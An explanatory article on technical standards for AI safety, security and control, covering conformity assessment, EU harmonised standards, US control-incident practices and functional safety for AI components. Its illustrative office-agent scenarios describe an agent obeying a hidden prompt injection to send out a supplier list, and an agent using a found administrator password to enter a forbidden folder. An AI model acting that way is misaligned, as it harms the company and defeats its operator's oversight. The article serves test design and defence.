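# Technical standards for the safety, security and control of AI systems

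## What a technical standard contains, and what safety, security and control mean

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Standards specify the pitch of a screw thread, the impact a bicycle helmet must absorb and how a laboratory measures lead in drinking water. Standards bodies now write them for artificial intelligence (AI). Some cover AI components in machines. Others cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and have no single intended use, or AI agents, which act through tools to pursue a goal with limited supervision. Much of this work concerns safety (the system does not cause unacceptable harm), security (it withstands attackers) and control (people can direct, correct and stop it).

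Four bodies come up often in this field. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), with delegations from many countries. Its European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee that the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts SC 42's standards where it can and writes its own where European law or needs require it. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is the third standards organisation that the European Union recognises, alongside CEN and CENELEC, and much of its AI work concerns security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that does research and testing and publishes guidelines, most of them voluntary.

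Standards are mostly voluntary. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that they can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. A buyer can also make a standard binding by writing it into a contract.

### The parts of a standard

A standard that someone can check a product against needs five parts. The scope is the set of systems the document covers, and the definitions give the meanings of its terms. The requirement is what must be true of the system, the test method is how to find out, and the acceptance criterion is the measured result at which the requirement counts as met. Drafters at ISO and IEC use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission.

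The sentence "the system shall be robust" has the right verb and looks like a requirement, but nobody can test it. For software that reads the total off a scanned invoice, a usable standard might run as follows (the figures are illustrative).

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Software that reads the total from scans of printed, single-page invoices; handwriting falls outside |
| Definition | Robustness: the ability to read the total correctly from a degraded scan, meaning one with a 5-degree tilt and 30 per cent less contrast than the original |
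| Requirement | The system shall read the total correctly from degraded scans |
| Test method | A laboratory draws 2,000 invoices at random from a collection the supplier has never seen, degrades each scan, runs the software once on each and compares the answers with amounts that two clerks typed in independently |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 1,960 of the 2,000 totals (98 per cent) are correct |

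A standard needs every one of these rows to work. Without the scope, a customer with handwritten invoices may think the result applies to those invoices. Without the definition, one laboratory may tilt the scans while another looks for images that an attacker has doctored, and both will report on "robustness". Without a test method, the supplier can pick invoices that its software reads well. Without an acceptance criterion, the laboratory gets a figure of, say, 93 per cent but cannot tell whether that is a pass.

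Even with all five in place, the drafters have to decide how large a chance of a wrong result they will accept. Software that reads 97.5 per cent of such totals correctly in the long run falls short of 98 per cent, but it would reach the pass mark on a sample of 2,000 about one time in twelve. A larger sample would make that rarer but require more testing. A higher pass mark would also make it rarer, but would fail more software that does meet the requirement.

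Running the test and judging the result are part of conformity assessment, the procedure by which a supplier or an outside body shows that a system meets a standard. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a guide for people who draft standards, counts testing, inspection, auditing and certification as conformity assessment activities. Its first principle is that drafters should separate the requirements on the thing being assessed, the methods for checking it, and the rules for the assessment scheme as a whole, including those for the organisations that do the checking. Its second principle is that drafters should stay neutral about who does the checking. In the invoice case, the same requirement and test should work whether the supplier, a customer or an independent laboratory runs the scans.

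### Standards for organisations and standards for products

The guide's examples of a "thing under assessment" include services, persons and management systems as well as products. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. An auditor can confirm that all of these exist and function without measuring how well any particular model performs, because the drafting rules for management system standards exclude product specifications, test methods and performance limits.

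So the company behind the invoice reader could in principle hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 and sell software that gets one total in five wrong, as long as it handled the fault in the way its management system prescribes. A buyer who wants to know whether the software reads invoices correctly needs a product test. But the test of 2,000 invoices covers only one version of the software, and the result may not hold after the next update. Organisational standards are useful here because a management system is supposed to catch problems in future versions.

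*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* reported in 2024 that standards bodies had mostly written terminology standards for AI, which build a common vocabulary, and that attention was moving to process and management standards. It said that standards for measurement and for product testing and performance existed but needed more work.

### Standards, specifications, reports and guidance

Documents from the same standards body can look alike but carry very different weight. An International Standard is ISO's main product and has gone through its full consensus process. A Technical Specification covers a subject that is still under technical development, or one on which members cannot yet agree on a standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use, collects feedback and may later turn it into a full standard. A Technical Report only provides information, such as survey data, experimental results or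 an account of the state of the art. It sets no requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply with" one is meaningless. When there is an urgent market need, ISO can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which must become a standard or be withdrawn after six years at most.

Voluntary guidance from a government agency is a separate category. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released ten practices for handling incidents involving AI agents during training and evaluation, the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the text, and the practices draw on established frameworks for incident response. They may well shape what companies do, but developers are not required to follow them.

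### Harmonised standards

In the European Union, a standard can gain legal effect while remaining voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness, which is about as unspecific as "the system shall be robust" in the invoice reader example. Harmonised standards are meant to turn this legal requirement into technical specifications.

The procedure, as the European Commission describes it, begins when the Commission sends the European standards organisations a request that names the legal requirements to cover. Their experts write the standard; Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. After the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if it passes, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex maps the legal requirements to the clauses of the standard. Authorities must then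 presume that a system that complies with the standard also complies with the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. This presumption does not apply without the reference in the Official Journal. A supplier may instead show compliance by other means, but then bears the burden of proof.

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas to support the AI Act. Risk management, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight are each separate areas. The Commission expected the first standards in 2026. It prefers to build on international standards where they fit, but the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires of suppliers, so the Commission requested a new standard. The standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems. A code of practice, endorsed by the Commission, covers general-purpose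 models. Companies may use it to help them comply with the Act, but it does not bring the presumption of conformity.

### Why US documents refer to "super intelligence"

US government documents from the autumn of 2026 use "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires executive agencies to use the new term in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. They need not change regulations, contracts or other documents they have already issued.

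The word is misleading for readers who know it from AI research, where it refers to a hypothetical stage at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain, as Business Today explains in *'AI is like fake news'*. Under the order, it covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" covers in an existing US statute, which Business Today paraphrases as any machine-based system that works towards objectives people have set and whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect a physical or virtual setting. The invoice reader would probably qualify. "SI" in a US document therefore doesn't imply any particular level of ability.

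*What's In A Name?* (2026), a note to companies from the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that little changes for now, since the order amends no statute and puts no obligation on private parties. The firm does flag a requirement that the president's science adviser propose a new legal definition within 60 days of the order. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, the laws that rely on the old term could cover different products. Both the old and new terms are in use, sometimes on the same page. NIST last modified its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, and the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. The NIST centre that worked on the ten incident practices is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); older documents use its former name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation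 (CAISI).

### Safety, security and control

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whatever the cause. No system is free of all risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Security is the protection of a system, its data and its behaviour against deliberate attack. Control, or controllability, is the ability of an authorised person or system to observe, direct, correct and stop an AI system. Control in this sense can be missing even when nothing has gone wrong.

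The example of an office agent shows how safety, security and control differ. A small company gives an AI agent access to its email and shared files, and a manager asks it to remove duplicate entries from the list of suppliers. The agent consists of a general-purpose model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The agent is allowed to read email, edit the supplier list and delete entries from it, but not to access the payroll folder.

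Two of the suppliers are a father and daughter who run separate firms under the same surname on the same street. The agent mistakes them for one supplier and deletes the daughter's entry, along with her bank details and order history. This is a failure of safety, because nobody attacked the system and the deletion fell within the agent's task and permissions. A standard might require that every deletion stay reversible for 30 days, or limit the share of wrong deletions and have a laboratory measure that share on a list where the true duplicates are known.

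In another version of the story, an email arrives that looks like an invoice. It contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to forward the supplier list to an outside address and then delete the original entries. The model reads these instructions along with the manager's request and follows them. This is a security failure caused by prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The list of known duplicates can't be used to test for this because it contains no hostile text. Someone has to write malicious emails for the test, and the result depends on how skilled they are at it.

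Now suppose there is no malicious email, and the agent comes across a reference to older supplier records in the payroll folder. It finds an administrator's password in an old message, opens the folder and tidies up the records there as well. If every deletion is correct, the company has lost nothing, and the agent would pass a test that counted wrong deletions. But it crossed a limit the company had set, and no attacker or manager had told it to. This is a control incident, in which an AI agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits or oversight. To test for this, testers might leave a password where the agent can find it and count the runs in which the agent uses it. The ten US practices of October 2026 address the same kind of event at the companies that train the most advanced models. According to ExecutiveGov,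 the practices target agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's rules, controls or safeguards.

The definitions overlap in places. The malicious email is a matter for safety as well as security because the hijacked agent causes harm, and whether the manager can halt the agent partway through is a question of control in all three versions. In each version the manager may find only that some entries are gone, so identifying which property failed requires a record of what the agent read and did. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A backup restores the daughter's bank details but cannot retrieve a list that has already been sent out, and a filter for hostile email does not stop an agent that picks up a password unprompted.

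## Why standards bodies treat the three separately

No single test would show whether the office agent meets a requirement to do only what the manager wants. The deleted supplier, the stolen list and the opened payroll folder would all breach that requirement, but they have different causes, and each cause calls for different evidence.

A test on lists with known duplicates measures how often the agent deletes the wrong entries, but that rate is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose the agent obeys one hidden instruction in 200, and each attempt is independent. A tester who sends ten hostile emails will see no failure about 95 per cent of the time, while an attacker who sends 200 has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The attacker can then try the successful wording on every other customer of the same product. Security testers therefore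 have to search for inputs that work, and report both what they found and how hard it was to find.

The payroll folder case needs yet another kind of test, in which the tester compares a log of the agent's actions with its instructions and permissions. The log is of little use unless the tester has planted a password or some other opportunity to overstep, because an agent that never finds such an opportunity will look obedient even if it would have taken one.

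Each failure also has its own remedy. Better training data on family businesses would reduce wrong deletions. Filters that the supplier revises as attackers adapt would help against hostile emails. Narrower permissions and a way to halt the agent would help with the password problem.

Craig Porter of the research firm Gartner expects breaches of internal policy, rather than malicious attacks, to cause at least 80 per cent of unauthorised AI transactions, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. If he is right, a company that paid only for security tests could miss most of its problems. His figure combines misguided AI behaviour with unacceptable use, so it gives no separate estimate for agents that overstep on their own.

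### Behaviour without a full specification

The case for separate tests would be weaker if AI systems came with a complete written specification. A conventional program for the same job might follow one rule: merge two entries when both the tax number and the bank account match. A tester can check that the code follows this rule and try edge cases, such as a blank tax number. A reviewer can read the same code to confirm that the program never opens an email or the payroll folder. Such programs still have security flaws, but an engineer can usually trace each flaw to particular lines of code and fix it.

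Nobody wrote a rule like that for the model inside the office agent. Its developer adjusted very many parameters until the outputs scored well in training, and no line of code defines what the model treats as a duplicate or as an instruction. The manager's request doesn't supply the rule either, because she didn't think to mention relatives. Ordinary software testing checks a program against its specification, but this model has no full specification. A tester can only sample its behaviour, and a sample supports conclusions about similar cases. Customers' lists, hostile emails and unattended passwords have little in common, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

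Results can also go out of date. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* describes a NIST report which warns that deployed AI systems can evolve, degrade or produce unexpected outputs over time. The NIST report divides monitoring into six categories, with security separate from functionality and human factors. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop said investigators can struggle to reproduce an incident because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions.

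### How NIST and the European Commission divide the subject

NIST separated safety from security in its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Safety is one, and security and resilience together form another. The remaining five are validity and reliability, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Control is not listed separately. NIST is revising the framework, so the list may change.

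The division goes further in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas in which it wants standards for high-risk systems. The decision replaced a 2023 request to match the final text of the AI Act and set a new deadline, but kept the same ten areas. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, had earlier described what it expected from each area in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*.

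| Area | What the JRC expects the standards to cover |
|---|---|
| Risk management | How a supplier finds and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and shows by testing that its measures work |
| Data governance and quality | How to choose and justify measures of data quality, including checks for unwanted bias |
| Record keeping | Which events to log, with a minimum set such as times, versions and user actions |
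| Transparency | What a deployer needs to know about the system's capabilities, limits and risks |
| Human oversight | How to select and test measures that let people keep the system within its limits and override its outputs |
| Accuracy | How to choose metrics and thresholds, and measure against them reliably |
| Robustness | How to measure resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the operating environment |
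| Cybersecurity | How to assess security risks, set security objectives and verify them by testing |
| Quality management | The supplier's processes over the product's whole life, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | The procedures for checking a system, and the competence of the people who check |

Cybersecurity corresponds to security, and human oversight covers much of control. Robustness is only part of safety, which also depends on risk management and accuracy. Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, and the Commission split them into three areas.

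The JRC's expectations for the tests support that choice. For robustness, it wants standards to specify the technical conditions and environments in which a supplier measures resilience. For cybersecurity, it expects objectives to apply mainly to the whole system, because fixes for weaknesses inside a model may be imperfect. It expects oversight tests to involve people where necessary. A laboratory equipped to measure robustness would not necessarily have the skilled attackers or human operators needed for the other tests.

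### When the AI system is the source of the incident

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which contains ten practices for incidents involving AI agents and gives control failures their own definition. A control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an occurrence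 that did not lead to a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agent that opened the payroll folder fits this definition because the company had put the folder off limits. If the company had said nothing about the folder or about stray passwords, an assessor would have to decide whether an implicit policy prohibited using them and whether tidying a few records was significant. The definition has no threshold for either, and the agencies leave severity scores to future work. Two assessors with the same log could therefore reach different conclusions, and a standard that adopted this definition would still need an acceptance criterion.

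The agencies compare a control incident with a cybersecurity incident, which US law already defines. A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent that breaks into another company's server during a test causes both, a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the other company. An agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authority may cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident.

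The line is less clear inside a single organisation. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. An agent that uses an administrator's password arguably commits such a violation, so the company could have both kinds of incident from one action, with no outsider involved.

NIST plans to carry a similar distinction into Special Publication (SP) 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. According to the news site MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. MeriTalk explains that the two are split because a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions. The plan comes from NIST Internal Report (IR) 8621,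 an account of the May workshop. NIST announced the report on 2 November 2026 in its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). It has set no deadlines for the new guidance.

At the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed the two categories, AI "as the object" and AI "as the subject". The first contains prompt injection, model theft and the poisoning of training data. The second includes a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon, a model that invents facts, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. These have different causes and remedies, so a Part B built on the second category would need further divisions to be of much use to a tester. The October practices already treat one part of that category separately, since they deal with agents that act without instruction, chiefly during training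 and evaluation.

Misuse is hard to classify because the system may work exactly as built. McGregor, in slides for NIST on a database of AI incidents, treats misuse as a security matter once a provider has put guardrails in place. If a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve, he counts that as a security incident. The same request to a model without guardrails would be only misuse, although the harm could be identical. According to Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, the working definition that NIST shares with CISA covers incidents in which an AI system is the victim or target, but not those in which it writes more convincing phishing emails for an attacker.

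### Where prompt injection belongs

Prompt injection is the hardest failure to sort by cause, because the attacker supplies the instruction but the agent carries it out with permissions that the company gave it. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA classify actions as instructed if they result from prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. These actions are therefore not the primary cause of a control incident.

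In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot. The article also objects to the document's intended audience. By the author's account, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of the outside organisations that the article lists was training or testing an agent when it was hit. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the security of such organisations, but the complaint about the audience is accurate. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and say only that the practices may also apply to deployers.

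There is still a good argument for excluding hijacked agents. A count of control incidents is useful to developers if it measures how often their agents depart from instructions unprompted. If hijacked agents were included, the count would rise whenever attackers became more active, even if the model had not changed. The legal analysis in the National Law Review also interprets the definition as depending on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. Prompt injection would still have to be dealt with, and Raunak and Cihon list it among attacks on AI systems, the subject of the proposed Part A.

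Some cases fit both categories, however. Suppose the hostile email asks only for the supplier list, and the agent finds the list locked and uses an administrator's password to get it. The attacker did not ask the agent to use the password, so that step could count as a control incident within an attack. Or suppose the agent reads an old memo in which a former employee told a colleague to delete last year's suppliers, and the agent obeys it. There is no attacker, so the deletion looks like an uninstructed action, but the agent has the same weakness that prompt injection exploits, since it treats text it was meant to read as an order.

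A responder may not know for some time which kind of case they are dealing with. ExecutiveGov reported that workshop participants said ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss both prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, and that they prioritised recording more of a model's reasoning. Those records would help investigators in either case. The emergency response is also much the same, because the company has to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and preserve the evidence before anyone can establish the cause. The case for separating incidents by cause is therefore stronger for definitions and tests than for monitoring or the first hour of a response.

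### Requirements that conflict

Separate requirements can also conflict. For a fleet of delivery robots, a drafter concerned with control might require that an operator be able to halt any robot remotely within two seconds. But anyone who steals access to the stop command can halt the whole fleet, perhaps in the middle of a road junction. A security drafter would want the operator to prove their identity and might ask for a second person's approval. These checks take time, and an expired credential could block a genuine stop.

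The drafters must also decide what a robot does when it loses its connection. If it stops, an attacker with a radio jammer can halt it without a password. If it carries on, the operator cannot stop it when that may matter most. A sensible standard would measure stopping time with the security checks on and the connection under attack. A robot could pass separate tests of stopping time on a quiet network and resistance to intruders without either test showing what it does when its connection is attacked.

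Records create another conflict, because the log that proves the office agent opened the payroll folder may itself contain salaries. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The October practices call for preserving extensive evidence, including traces of a model's reasoning, and the National Law Review suggests that companies reconcile this with their privacy and data minimisation duties before an incident. Monitoring has a similar problem. A program that reads an agent's output to catch misbehaviour can itself become a target, and the agencies advise organisations to treat that output as a possible carrier of attacks on the monitor.

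The European Commission anticipated some of this in its request, which says CEN and CENELEC must take account of the interdependencies between requirements and, as far as possible, state them in the specifications. They should also build security into the other nine areas, drawing on ETSI's work where appropriate. The JRC also wants the standards to state the trade-offs explicitly. But someone still has to decide which requirement takes priority in a particular product, and the right choice for a jammed delivery robot may be the opposite of the right choice for a jammed surgical robot.

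### Whether rights can stand apart from safety

Another objection is that safety, security and control leave out fairness, privacy and other rights, which cannot be separated from safety. Suppose a delivery robot fails to detect 1 per cent of the pedestrians in a test with 10,000 people, 500 of them in wheelchairs (the figures are illustrative). It could be missing 10.5 per cent of the wheelchair users and only 0.5 per cent of everyone else. The robot would still meet a standard that allows an overall miss rate of 1 per cent. The same fault would give wheelchair users grounds to complain about both discrimination and physical safety.

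The European Commission's request covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights together, and the JRC wants suppliers to address all of them in one risk management system. The JRC considers this new for AI standards, because existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI rather than the people the AI affects. None of the ten areas is called fairness or privacy. The JRC expects fundamental rights to be covered under risk management and bias under the standards on data. NIST's 2023 list has separate entries for fairness and privacy. A separate entry makes a subject hard to overlook, but a safety team may then leave it to someone else. Covering the subject across several standards avoids that problem, but there may then be no test that measures it directly.

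The three can be tested separately and still be governed together. A laboratory can report the robot's miss rate for each group, a security team can attack the robot's network connection, and an operator can try to stop it. The supplier can then bring the results together in one risk assessment. The Commission means roughly this when it says that the ten areas should form "one system" of standards and not be "isolated from each other".

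The reply holds for the wheelchair example, because the safety test needs only a separate limit for each group. It is less convincing where no limit has been agreed. A laboratory can measure how much more often a recruitment system rejects older applicants than younger ones with the same qualifications, but the measurement does not determine how large a gap is acceptable. If a committee of technical experts writes an acceptable gap into a standard, it has made a decision about rights, whichever of the ten areas the standard belongs to.

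## Safety of an AI component in a machine

Engineers already have agreed limits for injuries from machines and a method for staying within them, called functional safety. Functional safety deals with the part of safety that depends on a protective function working correctly when it has to act. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, covers every industry, and some industries have their own versions, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

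Consider a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. A neural network detects people in the images from the truck's camera, and the truck has to stop before it reaches them. (All figures for this truck are illustrative.)

### From a hazard to an integrity level

The engineers begin by listing events that could hurt someone, such as the truck running into a worker, a pallet falling or the battery catching fire. Under IEC 61508, they should first try to remove the hazard by design, for example with separate aisles for people and trucks. If some danger remains, they add guards and protective devices, and finally they warn the users. Functional safety concerns the protective devices.

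A protective device performs a safety function. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. It quotes the IEC 61508 definition, in which a safety function puts or keeps a machine in a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. The truck's safe state is standing still with the brakes on.

Next, someone has to set a tolerable rate for each event. One common principle is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Another is to require that a new system be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Suppose the warehouse accepts one serious collision in 50 million hours of truck operation. Workers usually jump aside when a truck fails to stop, so assume one such failure in ten causes a serious collision. The stopping function may then fail at most once in 5 million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷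 times an hour.

That rate determines the safety integrity level. For functions that act continuously or often, IEC 61508 has four levels.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

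The truck's stopping function needs level 2, and the level governs how engineers design it. Hardware fails at random, and engineers can measure failure rates on large batches of identical parts and add them up. A design mistake, such as a wrong sign in a formula, causes a systematic failure, which recurs under the same conditions until someone corrects the design. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are systematic. For software, IEC 61508 therefore lists development techniques and recommends stricter ones at higher levels. A claim that software meets level 3 usually means that its developers used the techniques for level 3, not necessarily that anyone measured a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ an hour.

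For verification, engineers trace each safety requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and to the test that confirms it, and then test the finished function on the truck.

### Where a neural network breaks the method

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sets out which parts of this method still apply to AI systems. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The usual techniques still work for the processor and code libraries that run a neural network, since these are fairly ordinary hardware and software, but the trained parameters are difficult.

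Tracing fails because the network, like the model in the office agent, has no full specification to trace. In TR 5469's example of pedestrians on a road, the drafter of a full specification would have to anticipate people in wheelchairs and every other case.

In a neural network, a fix for one risk can also interfere with the fix for another. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design a measure for each risk and check it separately. If the truck's network often misses workers in dark jackets, its developers might add 5,000 images of dark jackets to the training data. But retraining also changes the parameters that detect crouching people, so the developers have to repeat all their earlier tests.

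Testers of conventional software can find gaps in their tests by checking them against the code as well as the description of the task. If no test reaches the branch that handles a blank sensor reading, they know they have missed that case. A neural network has no branch for crouching workers, so tests can run every part of it without including a crouching worker.

As a partial substitute, TR 5469 proposes four questions about the test data. Does it include every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis? Does it cover the reasonable variations of each one? Is there enough data, and is it diverse enough? Do the results stay the same under changes that a person would consider irrelevant? For the truck, the test data would need images of workers walking, crouching and climbing in all the site's lighting conditions. The value of the answers depends on the quality of the hazard analysis. If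 nobody thought of a worker leaning into the aisle from a platform, the test images will probably not include one.

### How TR 5469 classifies technologies and uses

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology fits existing functional safety standards. An example would be a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand. For class II, existing standards cover only part of what safety requires, but developers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. For class III, TR 5469 identifies no methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. One component can combine technology from several classes. For example, its calculation libraries may be in class I and the deep network that uses them in class II or III.

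The report also has six usage levels, which depend on how the AI can affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions | The network decides when the truck stops |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without making its decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the brakes |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the stopping program |
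| B2 | A development tool for a function that does not decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that displays brake wear |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect influence on it | The network steers around people, so a separate stopping device has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network counts pallets and has no connection to the brakes |

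Existing standards are sufficient for any class of technology at level D. At the other levels, class II technology needs additional requirements, and there is no accepted way to show that class III technology is safe. Levels A1 to C also assume that training ends before the machine goes into use.

The scheme is weakest at the boundary between classes II and III. A supplier who wants a deep network to decide when a truck stops has to persuade an assessor that the additional methods are good enough, but TR 5469 sets no threshold for this. Because it is a technical report, it also sets no requirements.

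ISO/IEC's planned technical specification TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to contain the requirements that its predecessor lacks. ISO registered the project for the first part, titled "Requirements", in May 2024. The second part will contain guidance, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from the British standards body BSI. The third will contain examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of it on 11 April 2026. The whole series was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

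### Harm without a fault in road vehicles

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 deal with malfunctions, but a car can injure someone while every part works as designed. Suppose low sun reflects off a wet road. The camera records the glare accurately and the processor computes the network's output without error, but the network does not detect a cyclist.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. It requires the manufacturer to specify what the function should do and where, to look for limits in its performance, and to identify the conditions that make those limits dangerous, such as glare on a wet road. The manufacturer then improves the function or restricts its use, for instance by disabling it when the sun is low. It must also test the function in known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. Before release, the manufacturer must argue that the remaining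 risk is acceptable, and afterwards it must watch for problems on the road.

ISO/PAS 8800, a Publicly Available Specification from 2024, applies the approaches of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage training and test data sets as part of the safety work, and present the evidence in a structured safety argument. It also covers monitoring after release. Neither document sets a single failure rate that every vehicle must achieve. The manufacturer must choose and justify a target, and then faces the problem of showing that the vehicle meets it.

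### How long a failure-free test would have to last

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long test without failures. If a component fails at a constant rate of r an hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e⁻ʳᵗ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs a test long enough that a component with a rate of r or higher would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting e⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05 gives t = (ln 20)/r, or about 3/r hours.

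For a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, the upper limit of level 4, this comes to 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years. The warehouse truck needs a rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁷, but that still takes 15 million hours, or 17 years for a fleet of 100 trucks in continuous operation. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7/r hours. The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent and representative of real use, so a thousand hours in an empty warehouse at night provide almost no evidence about collisions with people.

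The argument predates the current interest in AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. The average time to the first failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, when running a single copy, and still 114 years when running 10,000 copies. They also examined whether developers could do better by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Removing six bugs from one experimental program cut its failure probability from 0.98 per input to below 0.001. On that trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

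According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at level 4, but another part of the standard states that such methods can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, did the same kind of calculation for driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate were 20 per cent below that of human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50 per cent chance of showing the difference.

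*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates in the billions rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is fair for a test in which only a handful of deaths are expected. It matters less for the estimate of 5 billion miles, which assumes about 43 deaths, and it doesn't affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which doesn't use the normal distribution.

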